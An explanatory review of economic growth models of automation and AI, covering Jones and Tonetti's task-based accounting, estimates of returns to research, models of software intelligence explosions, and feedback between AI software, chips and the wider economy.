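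People have barely improved since 1950 on this measure, which excludes better education because the official statistics already count it as an increase in labour input. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate today would be at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950, and the answer is probably not much.

The last column comes from a thought experiment in which Jones and Tonetti freeze the set of automated tasks in the first year of the data (1950 for private business and agriculture, 1987 for the other industries) but let machines keep improving at those tasks. Because of the cost disease, the output of the automated tasks becomes so cheap that capital's share of private business income falls from 35 percent to almost nothing, whereas in reality it rose to 42 percent. Further progress in machines then adds almost nothing to growth, and 87 percent of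 TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears.

The other industries lose less partly because their freeze begins 37 years later. Agriculture loses less because its capital share is high and its machines have the smallest lead. The experiment assumes that inventors would have carried on as before. If nobody could automate new tasks, inventors would presumably have worked harder on helping people do the old ones, and growth would have slowed less.

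There are defensible answers other than 87 percent to how much growth automation caused. If automation means only the moment of switching, its contribution is zero. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February 2026 talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share at around half. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti found that a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. They also put the machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector, but by March the minimum lead had fallen to about 3 points.

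### Dating automation with an AI model

No government agency records when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the literature. For each sector, the tool listed essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. The average of these estimates over all tasks is $\beta$. For private business, $\beta$ rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

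Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the "weak link" of their January version, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. The method is still rough. For example, in the instructions they print for the car industry, they tell the AI model to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

Jones and Tonetti's robustness test shows that these results are sensitive to the estimated automation rate. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the upper bound on baseline growth in private business rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, and the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In software, the lower bound becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti do not report the freezing experiment for this case, but with a lead of 0.1 points on a third of the economy,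 the minimum loss is only a few percent of TFP growth.

The conclusion depends on whether machines now do 81 percent of the tasks that existed in 1950 or about 64 percent. If they do 81 percent, automation was behind most of American productivity growth. If they do 64 percent, the data are also consistent with automation having contributed very little. The actual lead could still be large, because 0.1 is only a minimum, but the accounting would no longer show it. An AI model or a team of research assistants probably could not reliably tell these two percentages apart.

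The choice of $\sigma$ makes less difference. At an elasticity of 0.1, the private-business lead is at least 2.2 points, and freezing automation removes at least 57 percent of TFP growth. At 0.5, the lead is 6.2 points, and freezing automation removes 134 percent of TFP growth, so TFP would have fallen.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti model a loop they call a flywheel, in which automation leads to more automation. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better, so firms automate more tasks. Output then rises, and so does research spending. Jones and Tonetti assume that 20 percent of output goes into new capital, the population grows 1 percent a year, and people get 0.5 percent better at individual tasks each year.

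The model starts in 2020 and is run with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines everywhere improve at the pace measured for private business, with a lead of 3.6 points. In the second, AI breaks with the past, and machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Each version has three variants, in which machines eventually do every task, never do 3 percent of them, or approach full automation without reaching it.

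| | Private-business numbers | Computer-industry numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | About 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explodes, but only in the distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Eventually falls to 0.5% | Eventually falls to 0.5% |

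With private-business numbers, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than under constant growth. The three variants are indistinguishable for 75 years, so it hardly matters this century whether the last 3 percent of tasks can ever be automated. With computer-industry numbers, whether those tasks can be automated matters within a few decades.

The second simulation is better read as a description of what would follow if machines of every kind began to improve as fast as computers have. It is not a forecast from where the economy stands, because it begins with per-person growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the American trend.

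A single number, $\Phi$, largely determines how the flywheel behaves. It is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when an initial 1 percent rise in output pays for more research. In the variant that approaches full automation without reaching it,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{3}\left(\theta_L + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_K\right).$$

The one-third means that 1 percent more research eventually yields a third of a percent more ideas. In turn, 1 percent more ideas improves people by $\theta_L$ percent and machines by $\theta_K$ percent. In both simulations, $\theta_L$ is 0.5 and capital's long-run share of income, $s_K$, is about 36 percent, so $s_K/(1-s_K)$ is 0.57. $\Phi$ is then 0.95 with the private-business value of $\theta_K$ (4.13) and 2.06 with the computer-industry value (9.96).

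When $\Phi$ is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the last, and growth settles at $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth. For private business, with $\Phi$ at 0.95 and $n$ at 1 percent, that is 19 percent a year. The economy takes centuries to approach this rate, and the rate falls to zero if the population stops growing. When $\Phi$ is above 1, the feedback strengthens each round and growth explodes even with a constant population. For the computer industry, a rough formula puts the explosion 23 years after the start. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, because machines first have to automate the remaining human tasks.

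The private-business value of $\Phi$ is just below 1, the line above which growth becomes explosive. With everything else unchanged, a machine lead of 3.9 points instead of 3.6 would push $\Phi$ above 1, and the January version, which had a larger lead, did have $\Phi$ above 1. Halving the automation rate instead would lower $\Phi$ to between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on whether people's own improvement makes up the difference, and long-run growth would drop from 19 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 would lift $\Phi$ to about 1.3.

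So we cannot tell from the model whether growth would explode in the very long run if AI continued historical patterns. Its prediction for the next few decades changed less between versions, because an explosion with $\Phi$ barely above 1 is centuries away. The January version predicted output 19 percent above its old trend by 2060, and the March version predicted 13 percent.

The fast scenario has changed more. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth rising to 13 percent, which the blog Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. In March, the figure for 2040 was just under 10 percent.

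### How hard it is to substitute between tasks

Every result so far depends on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms use more machines in tasks that are already automated and also automate new ones. The measured elasticity includes both responses, but $\sigma$ includes only the first, so $\sigma$ should be lower. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many estimates that favours 0.3, and two recent papers that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

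This is good evidence that $\sigma$ is below 1, but weaker evidence that it is 0.3, because it only puts an upper limit on $\sigma$ somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The exact value matters, because the gain from infinite cognitive work is 19 percent at 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5. The estimates also come from moderate changes in wages and prices. The formula extends them to tasks that become infinitely cheap, and the elasticity may not stay the same over that range. If care became twenty times as expensive relative to everything else, people might find substitutes for it that nobody bothers with today.

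Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the income from computers. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of private business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, a fall that an elasticity below 1 predicts.

But the fall is surprisingly small for a $\sigma$ of 0.3. If computing had grown only tenfold relative to output since 2000, and computers still did the same tasks as then, their share of income would have dropped from 4.3 percent to 0.02 percent. Under the same assumptions, a drop to 3.0 percent would imply an elasticity of about 0.87. The data can still fit a $\sigma$ of 0.3 if computers kept taking over new tasks, which raised their share almost as fast as cheaper computing lowered it. That is plausible, and Jones and Tonetti's model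 works this way. The income share therefore confirms the direction of the effect but provides little evidence about whether $\sigma$ is 0.3 or 0.8.

If $\sigma$ were 0.5 and ChatGPT's automation dates were right, the baseline part of private-business productivity would have shrunk by at least 0.9 percent a year since 1950. That would mean people had been getting worse at their work, or businesses more wasteful, for seventy years, which is hard to believe. The dates therefore favour a low elasticity, but 0.5 fits well if automation was only half as fast as they imply.

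### Objections to slow growth

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it describes AI. Coey was responding to the January version, but the March version keeps the features Coey questions.

The first objection is that innovation in the model has no direction. A single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding up production, since those would be the most profitable to automate. This is true of the equations, but companies had the same incentive in the past, and their response to it is part of the automation record to which Jones and Tonetti fit the model. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes research easier to aim than it used to be.

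Coey also objects to treating the research process as fixed. AI may help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, which would make each dollar of research more productive. The model also has only one kind of idea, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI before it improves anything else.

Another proposal is to add digital workers to the model as a new input that grows through its own investment. This alone changes less than it seems to, because the model's capital can already grow without limit and do any task machines can do. Digital workers would speed up growth if they could do tasks that earlier machines could not, so this objection is about the pace of automation.

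Coey's last point is that the model assumes people and machines never share a task, so a better computer doesn't make a nurse any more productive at her own work. If AI tools made nurses, electricians and teachers 2 percent better at their work each year instead of 0.5 percent, growth would settle at 2 percent even if some tasks needed people forever. With the other private-business numbers unchanged, $\Phi$ would be about 1.45. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to model.

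Bayesian Investor expects faster automation than Jones and Tonetti do, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to carry over from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 barely reflect this change. Rapid progress on cognitive tasks supports the argument, but it is weaker for physical work, where it relies on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of this decade.

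Bayesian Investor goes too far in adding that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If energy became the scarce input, as the blog expects, the growth rate would depend on how easily the economy could substitute for energy. An energy shortage could still be easier to relieve than a labour shortage, because machines can build power stations, while new workers take twenty years to grow up.

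*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, argues that Baumol effects, or the cost disease, are overrated. In simulations with GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Growth usually still accelerated greatly under stricter bottlenecks. Even when Potlogea and Ho prevented workers from changing tasks and also made investors more cautious, growth was 12 percent when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

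Part of the disagreement is about $\sigma$. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's, and at that value the gain from infinite cognitive work is 87 percent instead of 19. The growth in Potlogea and Ho's results is also too fast to take literally. In their default simulation, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. A model that overestimates growth this much may be missing other obstacles, so its fast growth is weak evidence that Baumol effects are small.

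The speed of automation explains much of the rest. If tasks making up 30 percent of costs became infinitely productive within five years, and the people and equipment used for them moved to other work, output would grow about 20 percent a year over that period with $\sigma$ at 0.61, and about 11 percent a year with $\sigma$ at 0.3.

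## How research produces growth, and what automating it changes

The machines in the last two sections improve because people do research. If AI took over that research, better AI could help produce still better AI. This loop can accelerate or die out, depending mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Why ideas differ from machines

Economists call the design of a lathe nonrival because any number of workshops can use it at once, while only one workshop at a time can use the lathe itself. An economy can therefore double its output by doubling its workers and lathes and reusing the designs it already has. If its stock of ideas grows too, output more than doubles. In the Cobb-Douglas function, doubling capital, labour and $A$ together quadruples output.

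Paul Romer built a growth model on this property in 1990. Firms in the model pay for research because they can sell products based on a new design for more than they cost to make, and researchers build on everything discovered before them. If $E$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A E,$$

so technology grows at the rate $\theta E$. A constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, and twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate, permanently.

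Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen greatly while growth had not. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examines later American data, in which research effort grew 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, or nearly thirty-fold overall. In Romer's equation, that increase would have raised productivity growth of 1 percent a year to almost 30 percent. TFP actually grew 1.41 percent a year on average, with no such acceleration.

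Jones's alternative, in units that make the constant equal to 1, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains the two exponents. The first, $\lambda$, reflects "stepping on toes", which means that researchers duplicate one another's work. Jones took $\lambda$ to be at most 1 because, with this duplication, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. The second, $\beta$, reflects "fishing out", which means that people tend to find the easy ideas first. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, the number of researchers must increase eightfold each time technology doubles to keep growth constant. Romer's model is the special case where $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

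Dividing Jones's equation by $A$ gives the growth rate, $g = E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. For growth to be steady, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow equally fast, so $\lambda g_E = \beta g$, where $g_E$ is the growth rate of research effort. Therefore

$$g = r\,g_E, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The ratio $r$, or returns to research, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises after a lasting 1 percent rise in research effort. In models of this kind, called semi-endogenous, growth lasts only if research effort keeps rising. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 3.1, a common estimate for the American economy, $r$ is 0.32. At these values, TFP growth of 1.41 percent a year would halve in 23 years if research effort stopped growing.

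A sudden increase in the number of researchers speeds up growth only temporarily. With the same numbers, ten times as many researchers would raise TFP growth to 14 percent at first, but that rate would halve in a little over two years. The level of technology would eventually be 2.1 times what it would otherwise have been. So an AI workforce of fixed size could do a lot of good without making growth permanently faster.

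### When better AI means more researchers

An AI workforce need not stay a fixed size, because its own research can enlarge it. Let $A$ now stand for the quality of AI software. If a new algorithm halves the computing an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, $E = kA$, and Jones's equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad g = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

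Each 1 percent improvement in software changes the growth rate by about $\lambda-\beta$ percent. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, meaning $r$ exceeds 1. It is exponential if $r$ is exactly 1 and slows if $r$ is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research and development (R&D).

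When $r$ exceeds 1, the equation for $A$ has the same form as the hyperbolic one in the first section, with $\lambda-\beta$ in place of $\varphi$. Because $dg/dt = (\lambda-\beta)g^2$, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by $\lambda-\beta$ in every unit of time, so growth that starts at rate $g$ becomes infinite after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g}.$$

Suppose software quality starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 15.4 percent a month, which would double it every 4.5 months. Let $\beta$ be 1.01 and let $\lambda$ be 0.84, 1.01 or 1.40. The table gives software quality and, in brackets, how many months it would take to double at its current pace.

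| Month | $r$ = 0.83 | $r$ = 1 | $r$ = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (4.5) | 1 (4.5) | 1 (4.5) |
| 6 | 2.4 (5.2) | 2.5 (4.5) | 3.1 (2.9) |
| 12 | 5.0 (5.9) | 6.3 (4.5) | 26 (1.3) |
| 16 | 7.8 (6.4) | 12 (4.5) | 4,100 (0.2) |
| 60 | 260 (11.6) | 10,300 (4.5) | Infinite since month 16.65 |

Growth fades slowly when $r$ is just below 1, so software in the first column still improves 260-fold in five years.

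The last column uses Chan and colleagues' values. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the explosion comes at 19 months. The formula puts the explosion at 16.65 months because growth in the table starts at the 4.5-month pace and speeds up during the first doubling.

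As with any hyperbolic forecast, the date at which the calculation reaches infinity is not meant literally, and Chan and colleagues expect computational and physical limits to push $r$ below 1 eventually. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays the same, so software alone has to sustain the feedback loop. The next section shows how several technologies can feed one another.

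### Estimates of the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For American TFP that gives 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. In their 2020 article *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors got 0.32 with a slightly different method, assuming that $\lambda$ is 1. Their figure for computer chips was about 5. Chip research also needed more and more people, but chips improved much faster than the research effort grew.

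For software, Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good records. They treated a higher chess rating as equivalent to faster software, counting a gain of 100 points as roughly a doubling of efficiency, and estimated $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. They also studied other kinds of software, including computer vision, for which they had much less data. Together, their results put $r$ at about 1, but later papers draw different figures from them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, highlights the chess figure, at which the loop fades, and calls the evidence for software inconclusive. *GATE* (2025), which documents Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, takes a value of 1.25 from the same study, which is high enough for the loop to explode.

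Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ for AI more recently in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

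Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by the staff and compute of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of 0.85 a year, or 2.3-fold, and spending on compute at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7-fold. Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, or threefold. Weighting compute at 0.67 and staff at 0.33 gives

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

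| Technology | Returns to research, $r$ |
|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and co-authors) | 0.32 |
| Computer chips (Bloom and co-authors) | 5 |
| Chess software (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 |
| Software in general, as *GATE* reads the same study | 1.25 |
| Three fields of AI, from counts of papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| OpenAI, from its staff and compute (Ho and Whitfill's inputs) | 0.96 |

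### Why the software estimates are fragile

Most of the AI estimates are above 1, but not by enough to remove doubts about the method. The first difficulty is deciding whose research to count. A chess engine might benefit only from its own developers' work, or from the work of everyone who develops game-playing programs. A small new field usually grows faster than the wider field around it, so counting only the small field's research gives a lower $r$. Language models use ideas from computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out, and OpenAI has used ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research would probably raise their estimate.

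Even the 67 years of data for the whole economy are weak evidence of how research affects TFP. Bloom and co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil and colleagues found that this measure and TFP rose together so smoothly that the 67 observations are worth about three independent ones for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$. Their best estimate of $r$ was 0.25, close to the original, but they could not statistically rule out a $\lambda$ of zero, at which research would have no effect on TFP. Economists do have other reasons to believe that research matters.

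Measures of AI progress are worse. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that detailed records of software performance over time are rare. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field, so they assumed that progress had been steady, which is an awkward assumption in a study of whether progress will accelerate.

Poor data also make it much less certain when an explosion would happen than whether one is possible. Chan and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 and $r$ were still 1.39, the explosion would come after 47 months instead of 17. Past data give a better estimate of the ratio of the two exponents than of either one, but the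 date depends on their difference.

The most damaging problem is compute. AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI systems, and in the past both the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew quickly. In a software explosion, only the number of researchers would grow quickly. Starting from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up 59 to 75 percent of research spending. If researchers and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of two-thirds on compute, extra researchers alone provide only a third of the measured returns, $r$. An explosion then requires an $r$ above 3, and every central estimate for AI is below that.

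How easily researchers could do without extra compute therefore matters as much as $r$ itself:

| Elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute | Condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | $r$ above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with a weight of two-thirds on compute | $r$ above 3 |
| Below 1 | None: compute limits progress whatever $r$ is |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Researchers and compute were substitutes in the version of their model that gave very large experiments no special role, but strong complements in the version where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems.

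Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on compute as mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large systems from small experiments and can reasonably hope to get better at it, but the forecast of a tenfold acceleration within 17 months assumes they already have. Chan and colleagues define $r$ as the return to extra researchers with compute held constant, yet they take its value from a period when compute was growing rapidly. They acknowledge that this biases the estimate upward.

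### Whether estimates from human research apply to AI

All these estimates describe research by people, and AI researchers could be very different, partly because there might be far more of them. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. They divide the roughly $10^{13}$ tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by about 500,000 tokens for one researcher's daily work.

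The idea equation gives implausible results for a jump of that size. With $\lambda$ at 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 16,000 times as fast, and software that now doubles in quality every 4.5 months would do so every 12 minutes, which is too short for any useful experiment. Jones designed the equation for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and Ho and Whitfill point out that it puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. The 17-month calculation avoids the implausible result by starting from today's pace and leaving out the initial jump.

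The equation also leaves out some of AI's advantages, which partly answers this objection. It accounts for AI researchers becoming more numerous but not more capable, and a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Ord therefore regards models based only on efficiency as something of a lower bound. Most estimates of $r$ also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. But Ho and Whitfill note that if progress were measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, past progress would probably look slower, which would lower $r$. Replacing human researchers with AI therefore makes the estimates less certain, but it isn't clear whether it makes them too high or too low.

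Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and its improvements cannot speed up research until it is in use. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. He shows that progress cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, though growth can still accelerate even if it does not. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) works out the case of a fixed delay. With a three-month delay and an $r$ of 1.39, the number of doublings completed so far eventually doubles every 6.4 months. In the terms of Aghion and colleagues, the delay turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion.

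### Whether the data could reveal an explosion in time

Watching whether AI progress speeds up may not settle the argument, because discoveries come irregularly and a run of quick successes may be luck. Li and colleagues added this randomness to the model that Chan and colleagues use. In their version, improvements of a fixed size arrive at random, at an average rate that rises with software quality. The threshold stays at an $r$ of 1, so luck affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does.

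They then asked how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth with no more than a 5 percent chance of error either way. The observer has generous advantages, seeing every improvement and knowing both the initial pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next. With an $r$ of 1.39, the answer depends on whether progress comes in small or large steps:

| Gain from one improvement | Average date of explosion | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect it | Average wait until detection | Average time left |
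|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can detect the acceleration with most of the time still ahead if progress consists of many small improvements, but almost too late to use the evidence if it comes in a few big leaps. A real observer would probably take longer, because they would miss some improvements and would not know when the acceleration had begun.

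Uncertainty about $r$ matters even more than luck. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74 percent chance that $r$ exceeds 1. If $r$ does exceed 1, and luck plays no part, the median wait for an explosion is 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. These odds ignore compute. If an explosion requires an $r$ above 3, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, its probability under the same distribution is about 0.3 percent. For language models, a distribution of the same shape gives a 97 percent chance of an explosion without the correction for compute and 7 percent with it.

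Observers can track more than the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they split spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures could show the loop forming before output data did. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would test the compute bottleneck directly, but only a few companies have enough chips to check whether the results hold for the largest models.

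## Feedback between AI software, chips and the wider economy

The discussion so far has held the stock of chips fixed, so better software has had to sustain the acceleration alone. But AI could also help engineers design better chips, and an economy that AI had made richer could afford more of them. Davidson and colleagues combine these effects in one growth model. They find that a little automation outside software research can be enough for explosive growth, meaning a growth rate that keeps rising. The finding depends heavily on chips continuing to improve at their historical pace, and on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that still need people.

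### How the sectors feed one another

The central quantity is AI labour, $N$, the number of human workers that would do as much as all the running AI systems do. In its simplest form,

$$N = S \times H \times C,$$

where $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $H$ is chip quality (computing per dollar) and $C$ is the stock of chips in dollars. A 1 percent gain in any of the three gives 1 percent more AI labour, which then works alongside people in four sectors:

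- Software research raises $S$.
- Chip research raises $H$.
- General research raises TFP, and so output.
- Production of goods and services raises output directly.

Higher output pays for more chips, which raises $C$.

Tracing a 1 percent increase in AI labour through one round of this feedback shows whether the feedback grows or fades. The fractions of workers' tasks that AI takes over in software research, chip research, general research and production are $f_S$, $f_H$, $f_A$ and $f_Y$, respectively. The model combines tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function, so 1 percent more AI labour raises software research effort by $f_S$ percent. This eventually improves software by $f_S r_S$ percent, where $r_S$ is the returns to research in software. In the same way, chip quality improves by $f_H r_H$ percent.

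General technology improves by $f_A r_A$ percent. Extra investment then raises the output gain to $f_A r_A/(1-\alpha)$ percent, where $\alpha$ is the capital share. AI labour in production adds another $f_Y$ percent to output once ordinary capital has caught up. If people keep spending the same fraction of output on chips, the stock of chips eventually grows by the same percentage as output.

Adding up the gains in software, chip quality and the number of chips gives a second increase in AI labour. Growth explodes if the second increase is larger than the original 1 percent:

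$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{1-\alpha} > 1.$$

If the sum is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's flywheel.

### What it takes to cross the threshold

If the returns to research are 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general technology, and the capital share is one-third, the last term is $0.48 f_A$.

| Workers' tasks that AI does | Sum | Result |
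|---|---|---|
| 13% in every sector | 0.13 × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48) = 0.97 | Almost at the threshold, which is 13.4% |
| All software research, nothing else | 1 × 1 = 1 | Borderline |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.48) = 1.32 | Explosive |
| All production, nothing else | 1 | Borderline: this is the AK model |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 0.20 × 5 = 1 | Borderline |
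| All general research, nothing else | 0.48 | Steady growth |

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the model, also puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if automation is equal across the economy. That share is small, but it has to include some physical work, such as nursing and construction, as well as office work.

Chips account for two-thirds of the total in the first row. The figure of 5 for returns to chip research comes from decades in which the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and chip makers may not be able to sustain that. The threshold would be 29 percent if those returns fell to 1, and 40 percent if chips stopped improving altogether. According to the column, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in production. With the numbers above, it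 contributes five times as much as automating a task in production and ten times as much as automating one in general research.

Below the threshold, long-run growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If AI does a fraction $f$ of tasks in every sector, the condition's logic implies that growth is

$$\frac{1-f}{1-7.48f}$$

times what it would be without AI. Automating 5 percent of tasks raises growth by half, 7 percent doubles it, 10 percent multiplies it by 3.6 and 12 percent by almost nine. Davidson and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of 8 percent for the doubling. A small error in measuring $f$ or the returns to research therefore matters little at 3 percent automation and enormously at 12 percent.

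The condition does not determine when an explosion would happen, and an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode. Davidson and colleagues simulate an explosion within six years for the case without bottlenecks, shown in the table's third row. Software in the simulation starts out improving at a continuously compounded rate of 110 percent a year, which is a threefold annual improvement, in line with the trend in AI training since 2012. Davidson and colleagues call the starting investment rates unrealistic.

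Those starting rates could matter a lot. When the returns to software research are exactly 1 and researchers do not duplicate one another's work, the growth rate of software is proportional to the total amount of computing. Software's growth rate would therefore take almost four years to double if computing grew 20 percent a year, but only seven months if computing doubled every seven months, as the column reports the world's stock has done since 2022. The six-year figure is best read as an example of how fast change can happen in the model, because it assumes generous starting rates and no weak links.

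### When some tasks resist automation

The Cobb-Douglas function leaves out bottlenecks because abundant AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, so they extend the model by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, below 1. AI labour then becomes less useful as it becomes more plentiful, unless it also takes over new tasks.

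Suppose people must do a fraction $h$ of research tasks and AI does the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed

$$h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the human researchers could achieve alone. All of them are then working on the remaining human tasks, and those tasks set the pace.

| Tasks that always need people | Maximum research effort, $\sigma$ = 0.3 | Maximum research effort, $\sigma$ = 0.5 |
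|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 3% | 150 times | 1,100 times |
| 1% | 720 times | 10,000 times |

Any task that permanently needs people therefore eventually stops a growth explosion. Once research effort reaches its maximum, growth slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. But that maximum can be very high, and a thousandfold increase in research effort would transform an economy long before the last 3 percent of tasks held it back.

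If every task can eventually be automated, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. Suppose the remaining human tasks shrink by $m$ percent whenever AI labour grows by 1 percent. Once AI labour is abundant, each further 1 percent of growth in it raises effort in each sector by $m/(1-\sigma)$ percent. This number replaces $f$ in the condition and must exceed the same 13 percent if all sectors automate at the same speed. Each doubling of AI labour must then remove at least 4.5 percent of the remaining human tasks if the elasticity is 0.5, and at least 6.3 percent if it is 0.3.

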